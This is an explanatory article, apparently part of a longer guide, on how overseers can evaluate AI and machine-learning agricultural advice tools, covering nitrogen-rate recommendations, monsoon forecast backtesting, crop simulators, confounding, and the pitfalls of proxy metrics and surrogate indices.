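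Asking the same question twice isn't enough either. GROW's testers often got a different answer on the second or third try, which at least warned them that something was wrong. But a model can also give consistent answers that depend on the wording of the question. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested language models on choosing genes from a table of data, and some gave nearly the same list every time until a small change of wording produced a very different one. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models it tested changed some of their advice depending on whether the same odds were presented as a gain or a loss. For example, a chatbot might recommend sowing when told that seedlings have a 70% chance of surviving, but waiting when told that they have a 30% chance of dying.

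A tool can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose it always recommends 60 kg/ha more than the optimal rate. When nitrogen becomes more expensive, its recommendation falls from 237.5 to 230 kg/ha, as it should. It also gives the same answer however the farmer words the question, but the error costs the farmer $72 per hectare every time. Zhang and colleagues found that such consistent errors are common. In their tests, 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent across different versions of a question, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Discarding the inconsistent answers reduced the error rate by only about a third.

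### Testing on past seasons

Weather forecasts allow a stronger test because forecasts don't affect the rain. A researcher can give a model the state of the atmosphere on a past date, such as a day in May 1970, have it forecast when the monsoon will arrive, and compare the forecast with rain-gauge records. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested six AI models and one conventional physics-based model this way in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). Their results guided the choice of models for the Indian government's 2025 text-message forecasts.

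The researchers first had to define the monsoon's arrival in a way that would help with planting. A few wet days followed by a long dry spell can kill seedlings, so an established definition uses the first five-day wet spell that brings enough rain for the area and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. Checking for the dry spell would have required forecasts 30 days further ahead, so the researchers replaced that condition with one based on the usual date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south.

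They also chose scores that reflect the harm a mistake can do. A farmer who plants much too early can lose the whole crop, so besides the average error in days, Masiwal and colleagues counted false alarms, when a model forecast the rains much too early, and misses, when it failed to predict their arrival. Many earlier tests started their forecasts shortly before an event that researchers knew had happened, so they could record few false alarms. This test started forecasts twice a week from the beginning of May, as a real forecaster would have to.

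The monsoon arrives only once a year, so there were few seasons on which to test the models. Developers had trained most of them on weather from 1979 to about 2018, which left 2019 to 2024 as unseen years. Masiwal and colleagues added 1965 to 1978, although records of the atmosphere were less accurate before satellites. They compared the models with a simple baseline forecast, the average arrival date in past years. In the main monsoon region in 2019–2024, most models' forecasts for the next 15 days had an average error about two days smaller than the baseline's. For 16 to 30 days ahead, most models did about as well as the baseline or worse.

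A companion paper, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026), used a baseline that is harder to beat because it accounts for farmers knowing whether the rains have started. In one region where the rains had not come by 26 June, historical dates alone gave a 9% chance that they would arrive in the following week. Accounting for the dry weeks so far raised the chance to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains arrive after 26 June in about 21 years out of 100, and that in 9 of those 21, or a little over 40%, they arrive in the first week.

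The AI models alone didn't do well enough against this better-informed baseline at longer range, so the researchers combined two of them with the baseline instead of sending out the raw forecasts. In tests on 2000–2024, the combined forecast beat the better-informed baseline by about 15% at one week ahead on the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted to four weeks. Measured against the historical dates alone, the one-week improvement would have been 25%, so an overseer who used that weaker baseline would have overstated how much the forecast added to what farmers already knew.

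Even a skillful forecast may not lead to better planting decisions, so field trials need to test whether it does. Testing a fertilizer tool on past seasons is harder still, because an old harvest shows only the yield at the rate the farmer applied. An overseer needs records from fields where someone tried several rates in the same season, as in the Iowa trials, and those records must not have been used to build the tool.

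Testing a language model on a past season brings another problem, because its training data may include how the season turned out. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that models can recall such outcomes even when told to ignore everything after a certain date. Web search makes this worse, because results can hint at later events even when the search is limited to earlier dates, as examples in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) show. For a chatbot that advises on sowing, the safest test is a season that began after its training ended, with web search turned off.

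### Crop simulators

Crop simulators can estimate yields that are missing from past records. They calculate growth, water and nutrients day by day from the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions. An overseer can simulate the same field and season with 100, 150 and 200 kg/ha of nitrogen and compare the results, filling in a row of Neyman's table with simulated yields.

Developers already test AI advisers in simulators. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that uses the simulator APSIM to check season-long plans written with language models. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026) tested language-model agents that managed water and fertilizer over a simulated season of 241 days. It compared them with doing nothing, a fixed schedule, and a program that had learned by trial and error in the simulator. An adviser that cannot beat a fixed schedule even in a simulator is unlikely to be worth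 a field trial.

A simulator can expose gross mistakes, such as a plan that leaves the crop without water at a critical stage, but not mistakes about things it leaves out. *To Measure or Not* (2025) notes that modern crop simulators omit pests and diseases, among other causes of lost yield. In such a simulator, skipping a necessary spray does not reduce the yield, so spraying only adds to the farmer's costs. *WOFOSTGym* (2025), the paper on the simulator used in the 241-day test, warns that success in the simulator may not carry over to real fields.

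Wrong assumptions in a simulator can even make the worse of two tools score higher. Suppose the invented field gets its warm, wet season, when the optimal rate is 137.5 kg/ha, but the simulator leaves out the extra soil nitrogen and still puts the best rate at 177.5. A tool that recommends 177.5 gets a perfect score, although following that advice in the real field would cost the farmer $32 per hectare. A tool that correctly recommends 137.5 appears to lose the same amount. Simulating many years would not help if the same error affected all of them. The risk is greatest when the developers built the tool with the same simulator, because the tool will then share its errors.

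An overseer should check a simulator against real trials before relying on it, and matching past yields isn't enough. *NDRL* (2025) judged a simulator suitable for testing advice on cotton because its yield errors were only 5.0% and 2.7% in two seasons. But in *Modeling Long-Term Corn Yield Response to Nitrogen Rate and Crop Rotation*, a version of the APSIM simulator adjusted to match local data had an error of 8.6% in yield in one year and 50% in the optimal nitrogen rate. A simulator used to test a fertilizer tool has to reproduce how yield changed between different rates on the same field.

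## Why accurate yield prediction does not make a good recommendation

Machine-learning models trained on farm records have to meet the same requirement as simulators. Developers usually report how closely a model predicts yield, because harvesting machines record yield and anyone can compare the predictions with the records. But a farmer choosing a nitrogen rate needs to know how yield would change with the rate, and a model can predict yield very well and still get that change wrong.

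### Predicting yield and estimating the response

The optimal fertilizer rate depends on the slope of the yield response curve, not its height. If a model got the slope right but estimated the invented field's yield without fertilizer at 6,000 kg/ha instead of 5,000, it would overestimate every harvest by 1,000 kg/ha but still recommend the optimal rate of 177.5 kg/ha.

The opposite error does more harm. Suppose a region has equal numbers of fields on three kinds of soil. Nitrogen raises yield on each soil by as much as it does on the invented field, so the optimal rate is 177.5 kg/ha everywhere. However, farmers give their best land the most nitrogen.

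| Soil | Yield without nitrogen | Nitrogen applied | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 3,000 kg/ha | 140 kg/ha | 7,550 kg/ha |
| Medium | 5,000 kg/ha | 170 kg/ha | 9,888 kg/ha |
| Good | 7,000 kg/ha | 200 kg/ha | 12,000 kg/ha |

One developer fits a model that uses only soil type and predicts every yield perfectly. For a given soil type, the model predicts the same yield at any nitrogen rate, so the most profitable rate appears to be zero. A farmer who followed that advice would lose $630 per hectare.

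Another developer fits a straight line that predicts yield from the nitrogen rate alone. The line explains 99.9% of the variation in yield. Each extra kilogram of nitrogen appears to add 74 kg of grain, worth almost $12, so this model would recommend as much nitrogen as the software allows. On the medium soil, the true gain from one more kilogram is about 7.5 kg of grain. The rest of the apparent gain is confounding, because the fields with more nitrogen also had better soil. More records of the same kind would not help either developer, since no farmer in the region applies different nitrogen rates to the same soil.

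Trials with different nitrogen rates on the same soil supply the missing information, but a model can score well without using it. Suppose half the fields of each soil type get 150 kg/ha of nitrogen and the other half get 200. The higher rate adds about 312 kg of grain per hectare, while each step up in soil quality adds 2,000 kg. A model that leaves out nitrogen is wrong by only 156 kg/ha and explains 99% of the variation in yield, so getting the nitrogen response exactly right would raise its score by one percentage point.

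Takashi Tanaka, an agronomist quoted in Aarhus University's *When the field becomes the laboratory*, says that machine-learning models are mostly good at prediction, but "agronomic decisions are about causation."

### 1,020 models of one wheat trial

A trial on a working wheat farm in Gifu, Japan, shows how much the recommendations of reasonable models can differ. In the 2019–2020 season, researchers varied the rates of two fertilizers, one spread just before sowing and the other in early March. A harvester with a yield monitor measured the crop, and the processed data gave yields for 970 squares, each five meters across. The researchers also measured eight soil properties, including acidity and available phosphorus, at 52 points and estimated the values in between.

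Eight soil properties give 255 possible combinations of one or more. The researchers tried each combination with four machine-learning methods: random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, plus support vector regression and neural networks. This produced 1,020 models. They used each model to calculate the most profitable rates for every square, within the range that the trial covered well.

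Random forests predicted yield best on squares left out of the training data. Their average recommendation for the first fertilizer ranged from 270 to 427 kg/ha across the site, while the neural networks' ranged from 348 to 538. These are weights of fertilizer, about a quarter of which was nitrogen. At six random spots the researchers examined closely, the middle 90% of recommendations for the March fertilizer covered almost the whole range considered, from 222 to 444 kg/ha.

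At four of the six spots, the models' recommended rates for one of the fertilizers fell into two groups, one near the lowest rate and the other near the highest. Averaging them would have given a middle rate that few models recommended. The estimated gain from adjusting rates to each square, instead of using the farm's usual uniform rates, ranged from $150 to $660 per hectare. These gains are large partly because the farm received $1.16 per kilogram of wheat, about seven times the grain price assumed for the invented field.

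Such a split can happen even when the models predict nearly the same yields. Yields differed little between March rates of 222 and 444 kg/ha, so the models had only a small effect to estimate. At the farm's prices, each kilogram of the March fertilizer had to add 0.52 kg of wheat to pay for itself. Suppose one model estimates that each kilogram adds 0.4 kg of wheat throughout the range, and another estimates 0.6 kg. The most profitable rate is then the lowest according to the first model and the highest according to the second. If their yield predictions match at the lowest rate, they differ by only 44 kg/ha at the highest, about 1% of a 4.5-tonne crop.

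Nobody could determine the true optimal rates, or which models came closest to them, because each square's yields at the rates it did not receive were missing, as in Neyman's table. Although random forests predicted yield best, the researchers therefore declined to call them the best method for recommending rates. The trial covered one small site in one season, and more data would probably make the models agree more closely. But *Predicting site-specific economic optimal nitrogen rate using machine learning methods* (de Lara, Mieno and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in 20 wheat and barley trials, where two methods with similar accuracy on yield gave widely different optimal rates.

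### Simulated fields and causal forests

Researchers can get around the missing yields by simulating fields. They write the response curves themselves, so they know the optimal rate at every spot. Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues (2022) compared four methods this way in *Codes and Data for Causal Forest Approach for Site-specific Input Management*. Three of the methods (a random forest, a boosted random forest and a neural network) predicted yield, and the researchers calculated the optimal rate from those predictions. The fourth, a causal forest, estimated how much a change in the nitrogen rate changes the yield.

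A random forest repeatedly divides the data into groups with similar yields. A causal forest groups data by how much nitrogen affects yield, so poor and good soil can be in the same group if they respond similarly to nitrogen. The causal forest gave better estimates of the optimal nitrogen rate in every scenario Kakimoto and colleagues tried. They also found little or no relationship between how accurately a model predicted yield and how accurately it estimated the optimal rate.

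This is good evidence against choosing a model by its yield predictions, but weaker evidence that causal forests will work on a real farm. Real fields have wheel tracks, overlapping passes and missed strips that simulations tend to leave out. A causal forest also cannot adjust for a difference that nobody measured. In the region with three soils, it would have no basis for an estimate until someone tried different rates on the same soil. Jackson, Snäll and colleagues note in *Towards causal predictions of site-specific management effects in applied ecology* that most of the evidence for causal machine learning comes from much larger datasets.

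Tanaka and three colleagues recently reviewed more than a hundred studies of experiments on working farms. According to Aarhus University, they found that causal methods can improve estimates of yield response, but no single algorithm works best everywhere. Putting a dollar value on the improvement is hard because it requires real fields where someone has measured the optimal rate.

### Predicting a season that hasn't happened

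A fertilizer tool also has to work in next year's weather. Hegedus, Maxwell and Mieno (2022), in *Assessing performance of empirical models for forecasting crop responses*, tested five types of model on seven Montana wheat fields, each with three years of nitrogen trials. They trained the models on two years and used them to predict the third.

Random forests predicted yield best on six of the seven fields, but predicted net return, the farmer's income from grain after costs, best on only four. Part of the reason is that Montana buyers pay more for wheat with more protein, and the best model for yield was not always the best for protein. Even the most accurate model for each field had a typical error in net return of between $340 and $1,552 per hectare. (Typical error here means the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

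How researchers choose test data also affects how accurate a model appears. On one field, a random forest trained on 2019 and 2021 predicted the 2017 yields with a typical error of 627 kg/ha. When Hegedus and colleagues instead mixed all three years and held back some of the data for testing, the error almost halved. A developer who tests a model that way will report better accuracy than farmers will get next season.

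Even the net-return test checks predictions only at the rate each spot received. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about every other rate, so the test does not replace testing the recommendations themselves.

### Thirty-one nitrogen tools at 49 sites

Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues (2020), in *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools’ performance across eight US midwest corn belt*, compared the recommendations of 31 tools with optimal nitrogen rates calculated from field trials. They grew maize at eight nitrogen rates, from 0 to 315 kg/ha, at 49 sites in eight states over three seasons. They then fitted a yield response curve for each site and used it to calculate the optimal rate.

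The tools included soil nitrate tests, rules based on expected yield, light sensors that detect plants short of nitrogen, a crop simulator called Maize-N, and MRTN, which recommends the nitrogen rate with the best average return in past trials in the region. Ransom and colleagues counted a tool twice if it gave advice both for applying all the nitrogen at planting and for splitting it between planting and midseason.

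Only 10 of the 31 tools tended to recommend more nitrogen at sites that needed more. The best of them, a soil nitrate test taken in late spring, explained 20% of the variation in the optimal rate. Six of the 10 had a significant correlation in only one of the three years. Typical errors ranged from 70 to more than 120 kg/ha.

A single rate for every site would have done about as well as the best tool. With split applications, the optimal rate averaged 159 kg/ha with a standard deviation of 70 kg/ha, so recommending 159 kg/ha everywhere would have given a typical error of about 70 kg/ha. None of the tools had a smaller error. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but MRTN came close to it by using past trials. Its recommendations had no significant correlation with the optimal rate, yet its typical error for split applications was only 72 kg/ha.

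Despite their poor correlations, most of the tools led to similar profits. Ransom and colleagues used the response curves to calculate what a farmer would have earned by following each tool. With nearly all of them, the farmer would have earned an average of $50 to $154 less per hectare than with the optimal rate, after paying for soil tests and spreading. The differences between these tools were mostly too small to be statistically significant. Maize-N was the exception. Farmers following it would have earned $269 less per hectare because it often recommended far too little nitrogen.

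Both findings can be true because a correlation measures whether a tool can distinguish fields that need more nitrogen from fields that need less, while profit depends on the size of its errors. Profit changes little near the optimal rate, so a tool that stays close to a good regional average avoids most expensive mistakes without distinguishing between fields.

The invented field gives a rough idea of what a better correlation is worth. The loss there is $0.02 multiplied by the square of the error. Suppose the optimal rate varies from field to field with a standard deviation of 70 kg/ha, and a tool makes the best possible use of its information. Then

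average loss = 0.02 × 70² × (1 − r²) = $98 × (1 − r²)

where r² is the share of the variation in the optimal rate that the tool explains. Recommending the average rate everywhere gives an r² of 0 and a loss of $98 per hectare. Raising r² to 0.20, the best result in the trials, reduces the loss to $78. The $20 gain would not cover the $28 per hectare that Ransom and colleagues allowed for the second trip across the field in a split application.

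The "similar" profits still differed, however. Losing $154 per hectare instead of $50 adds up to more than $10,000 a year on 100 hectares. Results varied so widely between sites that 49 trials were too few to show whether most such differences were real.

The tools also differed in how much nitrogen would be lost from the field. Several rules based on expected yield recommended far too much nitrogen. Ransom and colleagues estimated the extra nitrogen lost from each site and the cost of preventing that loss, for example with cover crops. For the worst tool, this cost was $185 per hectare higher than at the optimal rate.

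### How much combining tools helps

Combining several tools might work better, since they measure different things. *Combining corn N recommendation tools for an improved economical optimal nitrogen rate* (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on data from the same 49 sites. For nitrogen applied at planting, the study combined a soil nitrate test, Maize-N and a rule based on expected yield. The soil test, the best of the three, explained 20% of the variation in the optimal rate. A formula using all three explained 46% and reduced the typical error from 76 to 60 kg/ha.

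Profit improved less. The most profitable combination, a decision tree, lost an average of $73 per hectare relative to the optimal rate, while the soil test alone lost $92. The soil test's losses ranged from $32 to $367 across sites, so a $19 gain is hard to distinguish from chance. About $32 of its average loss was the cost of the test and of spreading the fertilizer, and the other $60 came from wrong rates. The same typical error would cost $116 on the invented field, so real response curves are probably flatter than the invented one, which would make a better correlation worth even less.

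The formula would probably do worse on new farms. Ransom and colleagues chose its settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the data for testing, but they appear to have calculated the final scores on the same sites they used to fit it. The formula had seven terms, and an ordinary regression with seven meaningless terms would explain about 15% of the variation across 49 sites by chance.

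The decision tree also used the expected-yield rule, but it recommended less nitrogen when the rule recommended more. This may be because high-yielding soils supply more of their own nitrogen, but the pattern could also be specific to these sites.

Other researchers have reported larger improvements with this dataset. Ransom and colleagues list attempts that explained up to 57% of the variation by adding soil and weather data to existing tools, and up to 78% by also grouping sites by soil drainage. These results are promising, but the more formulas researchers try on the same few sites, the more likely one is to fit by luck. The 78% figure needs testing on new sites before anyone relies on it.

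### What to ask a vendor

If a vendor reports that a model explains 95% of the variation in yield, an overseer should ask how far the model's recommended rates were from the optimal rates found in trials that compared several rates at each site. The vendor should give the typical error in kg/ha, the average profit lost, and whether the model tends to recommend too much or too little. The trials should come from fields and seasons the developers did not use to build the model.

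The results should also be compared with a baseline, such as one good regional rate used everywhere. A tool that can't beat that rate has not justified the cost of its soil tests or sensors. Another baseline is the rate farmers already use. At the 49 sites in the Midwest, the rates that farmers and research stations normally used had typical errors of 84 to 88 kg/ha, and about a dozen of the tools had larger errors.

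The overseer should find out who chose the nitrogen rates in the training data. If farmers chose them, the vendor needs to explain how the model separates the effect of nitrogen from the effects of soil and skill. Records from thousands of farms don't solve this problem. *Measuring the Estimation Bias of Yield Response to N* describes earlier research in which combining data from different fields tended to distort the estimated effect of nitrogen.

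The overseer can check a model without a trial by asking for its predicted yields on one field at 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 kg/ha of nitrogen, with everything else unchanged. On most fields, the predictions should rise steeply at first and then level off. The soil-only model would predict the same yield at every rate, and the straight-line model's predictions would never level off. A curve with a sensible shape can still peak at the wrong nitrogen rate, so this check can rule out a model but cannot show that its recommendations are right.

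The vendor should also rebuild the model with other reasonable methods and soil measurements, and show how much the recommended rate for each field changes. If some versions recommend the lowest rate and others the highest for the same field, as in Gifu, the tool should give the farmer the regional rate and explain that the data don't support anything more specific.

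## Choosing early measurements to stand in for late outcomes

A vendor can compare the rates a tool recommends with optimal rates only after a trial and a harvest, and a developer who updates the tool every few weeks won't wait that long to judge each update. The usual shortcut is a proxy, which statisticians call a surrogate. It is an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. Proxies can be very useful, but some are much further from the outcome than others, and even a close one can move in the opposite direction from the outcome.

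### From satisfaction to soil nitrate

Suppose an overseer wants to know by midsummer whether a tool recommended the right nitrogen rate to the maize farmer. The table lists five proxies, starting with the least direct.

| Proxy | When an overseer can get it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Within days | Farmers can like bad advice |
| Stated use | Within weeks | Farmers may not have done what they report |
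| Observed practice | Once the fertilizer is on the field | Farmers can follow bad advice exactly |
| Canopy color | Early to midsummer | Leaves stop getting greener once the plants have enough nitrogen |
| Soil nitrate | Late spring | Later weather can add or remove nitrate |

Surveys are cheap, so developers often report satisfaction and stated use. In 2024 India's agriculture ministry texted seasonal forecasts to 9.45 million farmers. In phone surveys of some of these farmers, 89% wanted more forecasts and 90% found the forecasts useful for planting decisions, according to *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by Precision Development (PxD). Like the survey of FarmerChat's users, these figures don't measure how the crops did.

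Changes in practice are better evidence. PxD cites research in Telangana in which forecasts changed what farmers did. Those who learned that the season would be longer than they expected planted more land and tried new crops, while those who learned that it would be shorter planted less. A fertilizer spreader's records can show whether a farmer followed a nitrogen tool's advice, but not whether the advice was right.

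Canopy color, the color of the crop seen from above, depends on the plants themselves. A sensor shines light on the maize and measures how much comes back. Plants short of nitrogen are paler and smaller, so they reflect more visible light and less near-infrared light than healthy ones. The farmer compares the field with a reference strip that received plenty of nitrogen at planting. A formula from the University of Missouri then gives the nitrogen to add in midseason:

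nitrogen to add (kg/ha) = 280 × ratio − 224

The ratio is the field's red-to-near-infrared reflectance divided by the strip's. A pale field with a ratio of 1.3 gets 140 kg/ha, and a field that looks the same as the strip, with a ratio of 1, gets 56 kg/ha.

Plants with far too much nitrogen look like plants with just enough. Both match the strip, so the formula recommends another 56 kg/ha for both. An overseer who judged nitrogen advice by canopy color would notice when a rate was too low but not when it was too high. Farmers who judge a tool by yield tend to make the same mistake, so both checks could wrongly approve the same excessive rate.

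A proxy that works where its developers calibrated it may fail in other states. In 55 trials on Missouri farms, sensors raised profit by an average of $42 per hectare over the farmers' usual rates. *Active-Optical Reflectance Sensing Corn Algorithms Evaluated over the United States Midwest Corn* (Bean, Kitchen and colleagues, 2018) later tested the Missouri formula and two others at the 49 Midwestern sites that Ransom and colleagues also used. No formula came within 34 kg/ha of the optimal rate more than half the time, and average errors ranged from 74 to 147 kg/ha.

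Soil nitrate keeps rising after the crop has enough, so it can show whether a field has too little nitrogen or too much. Iowa State University's online *Late Spring Nitrate Test* uses a nitrate reading from the top foot of soil and the largest yield loss the user would accept from adding no more nitrogen. It estimates the chance that more nitrogen would raise the yield by more than that amount, and gives a range for how much the field would need to reach the optimal rate. The estimates come from 136 measurements in 62 trials on Iowa farms from 2023 to 2025. Yields dropped sharply where the soil had less than 10 parts per million of nitrate, and fields above 20 parts per million needed almost no more nitrogen.

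A probability suits this evidence better than a single rate, because even the best soil nitrate test was a weak guide to the optimal rate at the 49 Midwestern sites. The overseer can also check a probability across many fields. If 100 fields each have a 70% chance of responding to more nitrogen, about 70 should respond, but one field that doesn't respond proves very little. The 136 measurements provide less information than 136 independent ones would, because many came from the same trial and all came from three seasons.

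### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers have studied proxies closely because they face similar delays. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a test of whether a treatment affects the proxy must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually check this by asking whether knowing which treatment a patient received still helps predict the outcome once they know the proxy.

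If soil nitrate met Prentice's condition, two fields with the same nitrate would have the same expected yield, even if one was managed with a new tool and the other with an old one. Their expected yields will probably differ if the new tool also recommends a later sowing date.

The surrogate index combines several proxies. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, credits it to the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang. An overseer would first use fields with known harvests to learn how nitrate, canopy color and other early measurements predict yield. The overseer would then predict the yield of every field in a trial and compare the average prediction for fields that got the new advice with the average for fields that didn't.

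When its assumptions hold, the index can save a lot of time. Chen simulated an online experiment whose full results took six weeks to arrive. A valid index gave an equally precise estimate after two and a half weeks.

Doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) that a treatment can improve a proxy and still increase deaths. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

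*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives these drugs as an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy, and people with better proxy measurements tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. But one failure doesn't show that a proxy or drug will fail everywhere. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the CAST result, without direct evidence, to patients with different heart conditions.

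*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger in advance. To apply them to a farm, suppose a new tool raises soil nitrate by an average of 5 parts per million. In past records, each extra part per million went with 60 kg/ha more yield, so a surrogate index based on nitrate predicts a gain of 300 kg/ha.

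VanderWeele first asks whether the treatment could do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy. If a tool that would otherwise raise yield by 300 kg/ha also delays sowing, and the delay lowers yield by 400 kg/ha, the true effect is a loss of 100 kg/ha.

He then asks whether confounding could explain the link between the proxy and the outcome. If better soil accounts for half of the 60 kg, the true gain is 150 kg/ha. Passing a statistical test doesn't rule out confounding. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of the proxy and the outcome.

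Finally, he asks whether the treatment changes the proxy in one group while the proxy affects the outcome in another. If the tool raised nitrate only on fields that already had plenty, the gain would be close to zero.

### Predicting the effect of the next update

A proxy validated in earlier trials may not work for the next update to a tool. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, by Schultzberg of Spotify (2026), addresses this problem for software built on language models. Developers of such software score each change with automated tests, called evals, then decide whether it also needs a randomized experiment on users. The eval score is the proxy, and users' behavior is the outcome.

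Schultzberg proves that a proxy can predict outcomes across individuals without predicting effects across changes, and vice versa. For example, suppose every update to a farm tool raises soil nitrate, some by 5 parts per million and some by 10. Half the updates are for crops short of nitrogen, where more nitrate raises the yield, and half are for wheat that already has plenty, where more nitrate makes the stalks fall over and lowers the yield. Within each trial, nitrate may account for the whole effect on yield. But if the size of the rise is unrelated to the crop, it doesn't help the overseer predict whether the next update will raise or lower the yield.

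Conversely, a noisy sensor that predicts the yield of single fields badly can still track the effects of updates very well, because its errors average out over a large trial.

To find out whether a proxy predicts effects, an overseer needs a set of past updates, with the measured effect of each on both the proxy and the outcome. Noise in these measurements makes the proxy look worse than it is. In a worked example about a customer-support chatbot, the true effects of changes on the eval score explain 60% of the variation in their true effects on whether customers get their problems solved, an R² of 0.6. The effects on the eval score have a true variance of 4, and noise adds 1, so 80% of the variation a developer sees is real. The effects on customers have a true variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09, so only half of that variation is real. The developer would therefore see

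observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might discard a fairly good proxy. The remedy is to estimate the noise from each experiment's standard errors and subtract it from the observed variances.

This correction needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 past changes and noise with twice the variance of the true effects, the corrected estimate of a true R² of 0.5 had a typical error of 0.28. A farm tool with two tested updates a year would take 100 years to accumulate 200 changes.

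An overseer might pool different kinds of update to gather enough data sooner, but pooling can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose nitrogen updates tend to lower both the proxy and the yield, and pest-control updates tend to raise both, but within each kind the effect on the proxy doesn't predict the effect on yield. In Schultzberg's version of this example, the two groups have average effects of −3 and +3 on both measures, with a variance of 1 within each group. In the pooled data, each measure has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² is 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This makes the proxy look excellent, even though it can't distinguish a good nitrogen update from a bad one.

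A proxy with a true R² of 0.6 still leaves most changes to be tested. If the chatbot's developer accepts at most a 10% chance that a released change does no good, the developer can release 14% of changes and reject 6% based on the eval score alone, but has to test the other 80% in experiments.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline changes that the media site Upworthy had tested on its readers. An older language model, GPT-4o mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After the correction for noise, effects on the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in effects on clicks. At the same 10% limit, the method would have approved a change only if it raised the headline's rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it approved none. This is weak evidence about proxies in general, because a clear headline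 may not attract clicks and a rating more closely related to clicks might have worked better. But the method sent every change to an experiment when the proxy was poor, which is reassuring.

Bias in the grader is harder to correct than noise. Suppose 63% of an old chatbot's answers are good and 65% of a new one's are. An AI grader passes 5% of the bad answers from each, but it passes 90% of the old chatbot's good answers and only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. The old chatbot's pass rate is then 58.55% and the new one's is 58.3%, so the better chatbot scores lower. Grading more answers would make these pass rates more precise but would not correct the bias. Specialists can find this kind of bias by grading a sample of answers from both chatbots themselves.

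### Errors too small to detect

A proxy's error can be large enough to invalidate a conclusion but too small for a statistical test to detect. Chen showed this with data on 64,000 customers of a retailer, which had sent marketing emails to a random two-thirds of them. The proxy was whether a customer visited the website, and the outcome was whether they bought something within two weeks.

The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%, and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%. They also raised the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%. A surrogate index based on visits misses this last effect because it gives visitors the same chance of buying, about 6.15%, whether or not they got an email. It therefore predicts that the share of customers who buy will rise by 0.37 percentage points (6.15% of the 6.1-point rise in visits), when the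 actual rise was 0.50 points.

Chen hid 80% of the purchase records at random, estimated the effect from the rest, and repeated this 500 times. The index was wrong by 24.9% on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the effect found in the full data only 7.2% of the time. A test that compared the index with an estimate corrected using real purchases flagged a problem in 11.4% of the runs.

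Comparing the index with the estimate from real harvests is a weak test because the harvest estimate is much less precise. Suppose the index in a farm trial has a standard error of 30 kg/ha, the harvest estimate has one of about 100 kg/ha, and the index is 90 kg/ha too high. The error is three times the index's standard error, so the index's 95% interval will contain the true effect only about 15% of the time. But a 90 kg/ha gap between the two estimates could easily arise by chance, and the test would detect the error only about 15% of the time.

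Larger trials don't remove the problem, because they make the index more precise as well as the test. In simulations with 10,000 people, the index was unreliable and the test usually failed to detect it when 9% to 37% of a treatment's effect bypassed the proxy. With 100,000 people, the range was 3% to 16%. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the index was 49% too low and the test detected the error every time. In random subsets of 10,000 to 300,000 users, which are still far larger than farm trials, it detected the error in at most 27% of runs.

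A biased index can still be useful for choosing which changes deserve a trial. Chen simulated sets of 200 experiments in which a company had to decide early what to launch. Using the index cut the value lost through bad decisions by about half, compared with using only the few real outcomes. But this works only if changes affect the proxy and the outcome in the same direction. When the two effects had opposite signs in a tenth of the experiments, harmful launches rose from about 0.2 to more than 3 per set.

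### Correcting a proxy with a random sample of harvests

Prediction-powered inference uses real outcomes from a random sample to correct a proxy's predictions for everyone. Suppose 1,000 farms join a trial and a random half of them get new advice. The overseer predicts every farm's yield from early measurements, then weighs the harvest on 200 farms picked at random from the whole trial.

| Estimated effect of the new advice | Gain in yield |
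| --- | --- |
| Predicted, all 1,000 farms | 220 kg/ha |
| Predicted, the 200 sampled farms | 260 kg/ha |
| Measured, the 200 sampled farms | 150 kg/ha |

On the sampled farms, the predictions overstated the gain by 110 kg/ha. Subtracting that error from the 220 kg/ha predicted for all the farms leaves 110 kg/ha. The general formula is

estimate = 150 + λ × (220 − 260)

where λ is the weight given to the predictions. A weight of 1 gives 110 kg/ha, and a weight of 0 ignores the predictions and gives 150. A version called PPI++ chooses the weight that should make the estimate most precise, so useless predictions get a weight near zero.

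The method works even with a bad proxy because the sample is random. The predicted effect on the sampled farms will sometimes be higher than on all the farms and sometimes lower, but the difference averages out to zero. The overseer also has to make sure that the model predicting a farm's yield wasn't trained on that farm's harvest.

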